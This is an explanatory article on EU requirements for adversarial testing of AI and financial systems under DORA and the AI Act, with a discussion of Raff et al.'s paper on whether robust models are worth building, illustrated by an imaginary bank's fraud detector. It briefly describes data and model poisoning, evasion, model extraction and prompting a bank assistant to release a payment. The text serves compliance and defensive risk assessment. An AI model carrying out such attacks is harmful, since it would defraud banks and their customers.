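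Some financial rules set a minimum testing frequency. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), financial firms must test all computer systems that support critical or important functions at least once a year, according to FMA's *DORA*, a page from Austria's financial regulator. Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 26* adds that firms chosen by regulators must also carry out threat-led penetration tests at least every three years. These tests attack live systems using methods based on real threats. A bank's fraud detector may well support a critical function, but an ordinary vulnerability scan wouldn't reveal that five payments of €100 get through, so the bank should add its own model tests to the yearly tests.

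According to Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security*, developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models agree to run lighter evaluations at trigger points during a model's life. They also agree to reassess their safety framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think it no longer works.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act sets extra requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. *Article 15*, on the European Commission's website, requires these systems to have measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to attacks. It lists data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion and confidentiality attacks. Extraction isn't named, but it could count as a confidentiality attack.

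The article defines model poisoning as manipulating "pre-trained components used in training". This is narrower than OWASP's definition and different from NIST's. For example, editing the finished weights is model poisoning under NIST's definition but not under the article's. A compliance report should therefore describe the attack that was tested as well as name it.

Article 15 sets no pass mark and doesn't explicitly require an adversarial test, although a developer could hardly show that its defences work without one. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and ways to measure robustness.

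These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products that already have their own EU rules. A system on the market by then generally falls under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The amendment left the list of attacks unchanged, as the current text on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows.

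The imaginary bank's fraud detector is probably not high-risk. Annex III includes credit scoring but exempts financial fraud detection, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Mondaq's *High-risk AI in financial services* explains that fraud detection has to be the system's main purpose, so the bank could lose the exemption if it started using fraud scores to decide on loans. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page does class software as high-risk when public authorities use it to flag possible fraud in applications for public benefits.

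artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, which took effect in August 2025, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to conduct and document adversarial testing to find and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale harm to public health or security. The article sets no interval for repeating the tests. It also doesn't require these developers to test every product that another company builds on the model, so the bank still has to check whether somebody can prompt its own assistant to release a payment.

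In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte et al. identify shortcomings in both articles and try to connect the legal terms with those machine-learning researchers use.

### Do laboratory attackers exaggerate the risk?

Researchers often give their attackers more than a real criminal would have, such as the model's weights. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, a 2025 conference paper by Raff, Benaroch and Farris, argues that most companies have no immediate need for robust models and that better design around the model would often protect them at lower cost.

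They compare an ordinary model of accuracy A with a robust model whose accuracy is lower by z. A share p of all inputs are attacks. These always fool the ordinary model, while the robust model gets them wrong only as often as it does other inputs. If every error costs the same, the two models do equally well when

(1 − p)(1 − A) + p = 1 − A + z

which simplifies to z = pA. If A is 95% and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth building. That leaves room for a loss of less than one percentage point, before counting the extra cost of training.

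As with the robust image classifiers, much depends on how much harm a successful attack does. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, for instance when criminals move a fraudulent loan abroad. If a successful attack costs k times as much as an ordinary error, the largest acceptable loss of accuracy becomes

z = kpA/(1 − p + kp)

Raff and colleagues recommend carefully checking a random sample of decisions to set an upper limit on p. If checkers who can recognise an attack find none in 3,000 payments, the rule of three puts that limit at about 0.1%. With p at that limit and A still at 95%, the robust model could lose about 0.1 percentage points if all errors cost the same, but 8.6 points if attacks cost 100 times as much.

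Raff and colleagues also rate evasion with limited knowledge as a realistic attack on an average company, but white-box attacks as impractical, because anyone with that much access usually has an easier option. For example, somebody who can secretly alter a patient's scan could edit the medical record instead. In one case they discuss, thieves used stolen photos and deepfakes to fool face recognition at a Chinese tax office and obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues would have added stronger identity checks, such as in-person registration and a digital key, instead of making the face recognition more robust.

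Some of their other ratings look too low. They call poisoning unrealistic, but their case studies leave out attacks carried out by hand, such as the one on Microsoft's Tay chatbot. They also doubt that stealing a model makes sense, because the copy will never be better than the original. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2026 suggest that some rivals think a copy is still worth making.

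They recommend retraining a model regularly, for example every quarter, so that attacks prepared against the old version stop working. This could protect the bank from some evasions, but each retraining also uses any poisoned payments that have passed the sixty-day mark, a risk they don't discuss.

Raff and colleagues make exceptions for governments, for companies whose models others build on, and for banks, where the possible rewards attract constant attacks. Their argument therefore applies less to the fraud detector than to, say, a camera that sorts parts in a factory.

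The reason to test for the worst case is that attackers can learn more over time. In another of the paper's cases, a badly configured web service exposed a face recognition company's code and training data. A test that assumed attackers knew neither would have been out of date as soon as somebody found them. A model that passes a test against a weak attacker may also fail once somebody publishes a better tool. A model that truly withstands a white-box attacker also withstands weaker attackers who keep to the same limits.

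The bank can use a white-box test to find out which attacks are possible and a realistic threat model to decide what to fix first. If the white-box search finds an evasion that needs the exact weights and gains a thief €20, the bank can record it and wait. If the search finds that a disguised laptop can send €625, the bank should fix the device check even if the weights are safe, because a thief could find it by guessing.
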